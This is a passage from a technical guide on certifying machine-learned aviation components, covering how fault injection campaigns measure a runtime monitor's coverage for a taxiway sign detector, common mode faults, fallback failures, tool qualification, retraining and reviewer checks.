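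| Monitor result delayed | Whether the switch still acts while the aircraft can stop |
| Input hovering at the monitor's limit | Whether the output flips back and forth |
| Switch stuck, or selecting both sources or neither | Whether the controller notices that it does not have exactly one valid source |
| Fallback already failed (outdated map, lost position) | Whether the system announces a total loss instead of switching |

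A monitor stuck at "valid" is the most dangerous of these, because the system looks normal until the network makes an error. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor fails this way once in 100,000 hours. If a self-test runs before every four-hour flight, the monitor is out of action for 0.002% of the time on average. If the fault can be found only at an inspection every 3,000 hours, the monitor is out of action for 1.5% of the time, and its coverage cannot exceed 98.5%, however well it performs in tests.

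Delays also need a budget. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard added up the delays of the inputs, the decision and the recovery function, and the time the aircraft and any human need to respond. If the sign detector's monitor waits for three bad images and the switch and crew message take another 0.3 seconds, the aircraft covers 9 metres at top taxi speed. The design does not have 9 metres to spare, so the network would have to work with fewer images or the aircraft would have to taxi more slowly.

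Nagarajan and colleagues warn against frequent switching between the main function and the fallback. In patchy fog, the measured visibility might cross its limit once a second. If every switch clears the count of detections, the component never collects 12 images and so never confirms a sign. Using two limits can remedy this, for example by withdrawing the alert below 200 metres and restoring it only after ten seconds above 250 metres. The engineer should test this remedy with a slowly varying visibility, because a single jump from clear air to dense fog would not reveal the problem.

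### Faults that hit the monitor and the network together

A fault tree uses an AND gate to combine "the network errs" and "the monitor does not catch the error". Common mode analysis has to examine this gate like any other AND gate, and fault injection can test it. The engineer injects each fault at or before the point where the paths to the network and the monitor divide, so that both receive the fault.

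The swapped red and blue channels from the list of failure modes are a good test case if the swap happens before the image reaches both the network and the image check. The swap leaves the saturation of each pixel unchanged and barely alters the brightness, entropy or edges, so the image check accepts the picture. If the engineer injected the error only on the network's side, a comparison of the two images might catch it, and the test would then show a protection that the aircraft doesn't have.

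Fenn and colleagues describe a related design problem, which arises when the monitor receives images that the learned component has already pre-processed. This arrangement is convenient, but a fault in the pre-processing can make both the monitor and the learned component fail. The pre-processing therefore needs the monitor's assurance level instead of the learned component's.

Other shared faults to inject are a frozen camera image, a processor that slows down from heat, a brief dip in a common power supply, and a memory fault in an area that both programs use. The monitor and the network can also share training data. Fenn and colleagues note that many monitors for unfamiliar images are themselves learned models. A monitor trained on the same images as the network may treat the kinds of images missing from that data as normal.

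If just one dangerous error in 500 has a cause that also stops the monitor from detecting the error, the monitor's coverage cannot exceed 99.8%. A monitor with a separate sensor avoids many of these shared causes, but its sensor may capture less information than the network's camera.

### What 3,000 injections can support

Suppose the sign detector is to support automatic braking, and the designers allow one dangerous output in 100,000 encounters with a sign. Without a monitor, the learned component gives one in 100 (both figures are invented). With detection coverage C, the rate of dangerous outputs that remain is

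10⁻² × (1 − C).

To reduce this to 10⁻⁵, C has to be 99.9%. The formula used earlier for encounters without a failure also gives the number of injections without a miss that supports this figure at 95% confidence:

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000.

If the plan permits one miss, the campaign needs about 4,700 injections, and if it permits two, about 6,300.

Only injections that would have caused a dangerous output count towards N. Suppose an engineer injects 10,000 faults, of which 9,000 change nothing, 990 are dangerous and caught, and 10 are dangerous and missed. N is then 1,000, and coverage is 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. Counting the harmless faults as successes would wrongly give 99.9%. The engineer can avoid this mistake by running every fault twice, once with the monitor connected and once with it disconnected.

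The calculation also leaves out the fallback and the false alarms. If a is the share of correct outputs that the monitor rejects, and f is the probability that the switch or fallback fails when needed, the total is

P(dangerous) = p × (1 − C) + (p × C + (1 − p) × a) × f,

where p is the component's own rate of dangerous outputs. The term with a is there because a false alarm replaces a correct answer with the fallback's answer, which may be wrong. Take p = 0.01, C = 99.95%, a = 5% and f = 0.0005. Without false alarms the total would be 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, just within the budget. With them it is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the fallback could fail at most once in about 12,000 uses.

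False alarms would also cause about five in six withdrawals. With two signs per flight, the crew would see one roughly every eight flights and might stop taking the message seriously.

### Why "representative" is the weak premise

The figure of 3,000 is valid only if the injected errors resemble those in service, in kind and in proportion. Suppose the monitor catches all 3,000 errors in a campaign of frozen video, black images and noise, but 1% of the dangerous errors in service come from low sun, and the monitor catches only half of these. Its coverage in service is then 99.5%, and dangerous outputs are five times as frequent as the budget allows. Injecting more of the same faults would increase confidence in the wrong coverage figure.

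The 99.9% figure holds only if causes that the campaign left out and the monitor cannot detect account for less than one dangerous error in 1,000. Confirming this takes about 3,000 naturally occurring errors, all with causes on the list, and collecting that many errors takes about 300,000 encounters. As with two redundant channels, this is at least as much work as testing the complete system directly. Fault injection avoids the work only by assuming that the omitted, undetectable causes are that rare.

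Natural errors are better evidence, but few are available. A test of 15,000 encounters would produce about 150 natural errors. If the monitor caught them all, we could conclude with 95% confidence that its coverage is at least 98%, which would limit the rate of dangerous outputs to at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴. The test would also support that limit directly, because none of the 15,000 encounters would have produced a dangerous output.

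Repeated scenes weaken the premise further, as they do in encounter tests. If 3,000 injections use only 30 video sequences, they may support a claim of only 90% coverage.

Fault injection is more convincing for faults that the engineer can reproduce exactly. For example, a frozen image is the same in the laboratory as on the aircraft, and a frame counter detects it the same way in both. For errors caused by the scene, the developer should take the test images from recorded taxiing, keep the conditions in their expected proportions, and report the coverage for each condition separately.

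### Entering the results in the fault tree

The fault tree for an undetected missed sign needs three branches under an OR gate. In the first, the component errs and the monitor misses the error. In the second, the monitor withdraws the output, rightly or wrongly, and the switch or fallback fails. The third contains the causes that make both the component and the monitor fail, each of which should be its own event and not placed under an AND gate.

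| Result | Use in the fault tree |
|---|---|
| Failures of the complete system over independent, realistic encounters | Probability, at the upper confidence limit |
| Measured upset rate of the chip and dangerous share from random injections | Probability |
| Coverage of an exactly reproducible fault, such as frozen video | Probability, for that fault only |
| Coverage of network errors in altered or simulated images | Qualitative, until field data support the mix of conditions |
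| Targeted bit flips and searches for harmful patterns | Qualitative; they show that a weakness exists, not how often it matters |
| Formal proof for single images | Qualitative; it gives no probability for other images |
| Simulator trials with a few dozen crews | Qualitative, unless the claim is very modest |

If a campaign of 3,000 trials produces no misses, the engineer enters a miss probability of 0.001, the 95% upper confidence limit, rather than zero. If the component's error rate is also a 95% limit, the confidence that both limits hold may be as low as 90%, so the report should not claim 95% confidence for their product.

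Qualitative results can still change the design. If a targeted bit flip disables the alert, engineers have a reason to protect that part of memory, even though the frequency of such flips is unknown. The results can also show that the fallback has harmful effects, such as a message that distracts the crew at a runway crossing. The engineers then have to add a failure condition to the hazard assessment.

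Some findings mean that the common mode analysis has to start again for the gate concerned:

- One injected fault affects both inputs of an AND gate.
- The monitor's coverage falls in the same conditions in which the network's errors rise.
- Two parts fail together and nobody can explain why.
- A test reveals a shared file, library, clock or power supply that is not on the checklist.

Even a few misses can be informative. Suppose a monitor misses two of 3,000 injected errors, and both occur among the 40 injections with low sun. If the misses were unrelated to the sun, the probability that both would occur in low sun would be about one in 5,600. The overall miss rate is below 0.1%, but the rate in low sun is 5%, so the analyst should look for a cause that the network and the monitor share.

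### Qualifying the injection tool

DO-178C requires a developer to qualify a tool that replaces, reduces or automates a required activity, unless someone verifies its output. A fault injection tool is a verification tool, which can fail to reveal an error in the aircraft's software but should not be able to introduce one. DO-330, the companion document on tools, normally assigns such a tool the lowest qualification level. At DAL A or B, the level rises by one if the applicant uses the results to justify leaving out other verification.

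The engineer can find the most likely tool errors with a few control runs. Injecting a fault with a known effect, such as a black image, shows whether faults reach their target. A run with the tool connected but no fault injected should give the same outputs and timing as a run without the tool. After each injection, the program should read back the changed value, and later confirm that it has restored the original so that the fault doesn't carry over into the next test.

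If fault injection needs extra code in the aircraft's software, the developer has to remove that code before delivery and repeat a sample of the tests on the final version. Otherwise, an intruder could use the code to disable the monitor.

### Repeating the work after retraining

Retraining changes all the parameters at once, so the new model can make different errors from the old one even if overall accuracy improves. If a new version fixes the old one's errors on 30 test images but fails on 20 that the old one got right, the score rises, but the monitor has never been tested on those 20 new errors.

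Nagarajan and colleagues say the ASTM standard aims to make upgrades easier. A developer could improve the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval, because the monitor and fallback keep the aircraft safe. This works when the safety argument doesn't depend on the function's particular errors. In one of their examples, a monitor ends an unmanned cargo aircraft's flight if the aircraft leaves a permitted area, whatever the reason. But a monitor with 99.9% coverage of the errors of one sign detection model may have much lower coverage of the next model's errors.

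| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Frame counter, timers, file checks and switch logic | Rerun a sample, and all of it if interfaces or timing have changed |
| Checks of airport, speed and visibility | Keep, if the operational design domain is the same |
| Image statistics | Recalculate if the training data have changed |
| Confidence thresholds and stored internal ranges | Set again from the new model |
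| Detection coverage for network errors | Measure again |
| Dangerous share of bit flips in the weights | Measure again |
| Shared errors with another network | Measure again, on images that neither team used |

Dmitriev and colleagues suggest recording the activation ranges of a network's units on normal images and using those ranges to recognise abnormal images. The ranges apply only to the weights they were recorded with, so if an update replaces the model but keeps the old ranges, the monitor could raise false alarms or miss errors. The list of approved file sets should therefore specify which model each monitor file belongs to.

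The test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* recommends that a separate quality or certification team keep a set of images that developers never see, and that the applicant log every change to the data as a formal engineering change. If the team reveals which images failed and the developers add similar ones to the training data, the next score on the same set will be too favourable, and the team will need new images.

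### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can judge much of a campaign without repeating any tests, by asking for specific records:

1. For each AND gate that includes a monitor, the list of causes that could defeat both inputs, and the injection that tested each one.
2. The definition of a dangerous output, with a date before the first test.
3. The number of injections that were dangerous without the monitor, and the number that it caught in time.
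4. The number of different scenes, airports and days behind that total.
5. The evidence that the mix of injected errors matches the mix in service.
6. The false alarm rate in the same tests, with the same thresholds.
7. The failure rate of the fallback in the conditions where the monitor calls on it.
8. The versions of the model, monitor, thresholds and tool, compared with those on the aircraft.

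A lenient pass criterion is a common sign of an inadequate campaign. In the robustness tests by Dmitriev and colleagues, some images show a sign in poor light or visibility, and the test accepts either a correct detection or no detection, so a detector that never reported anything would pass every robustness test. This criterion may be tolerable for a pilot's aid with a minor failure condition, but it cannot support a claim about detecting missed signs.

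Reusing the test images is another problem. Dmitriev and colleagues alternated training and testing until the network reached the required precision on the synthetic test images. They then tested it on about 50 real images and reported an average precision above 99% for real and synthetic images combined. Even if the network made no errors on 50 real images, that would show only that its error rate is below about 6%. The developers describe the real-image test as a demonstration of the concept, and a reviewer should not accept it as more than that.

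The reviewer should also be suspicious if the faults in the campaign match the monitor's design too closely. A frame counter will catch every frozen image, so testing it with 3,000 frozen images adds little to testing it with 30. A useful campaign increases each disturbance until the monitor fails and records the level at which that happens. If the report contains no misses, the reviewer can ask someone outside the project to choose 50 new faults and watch the team run them.
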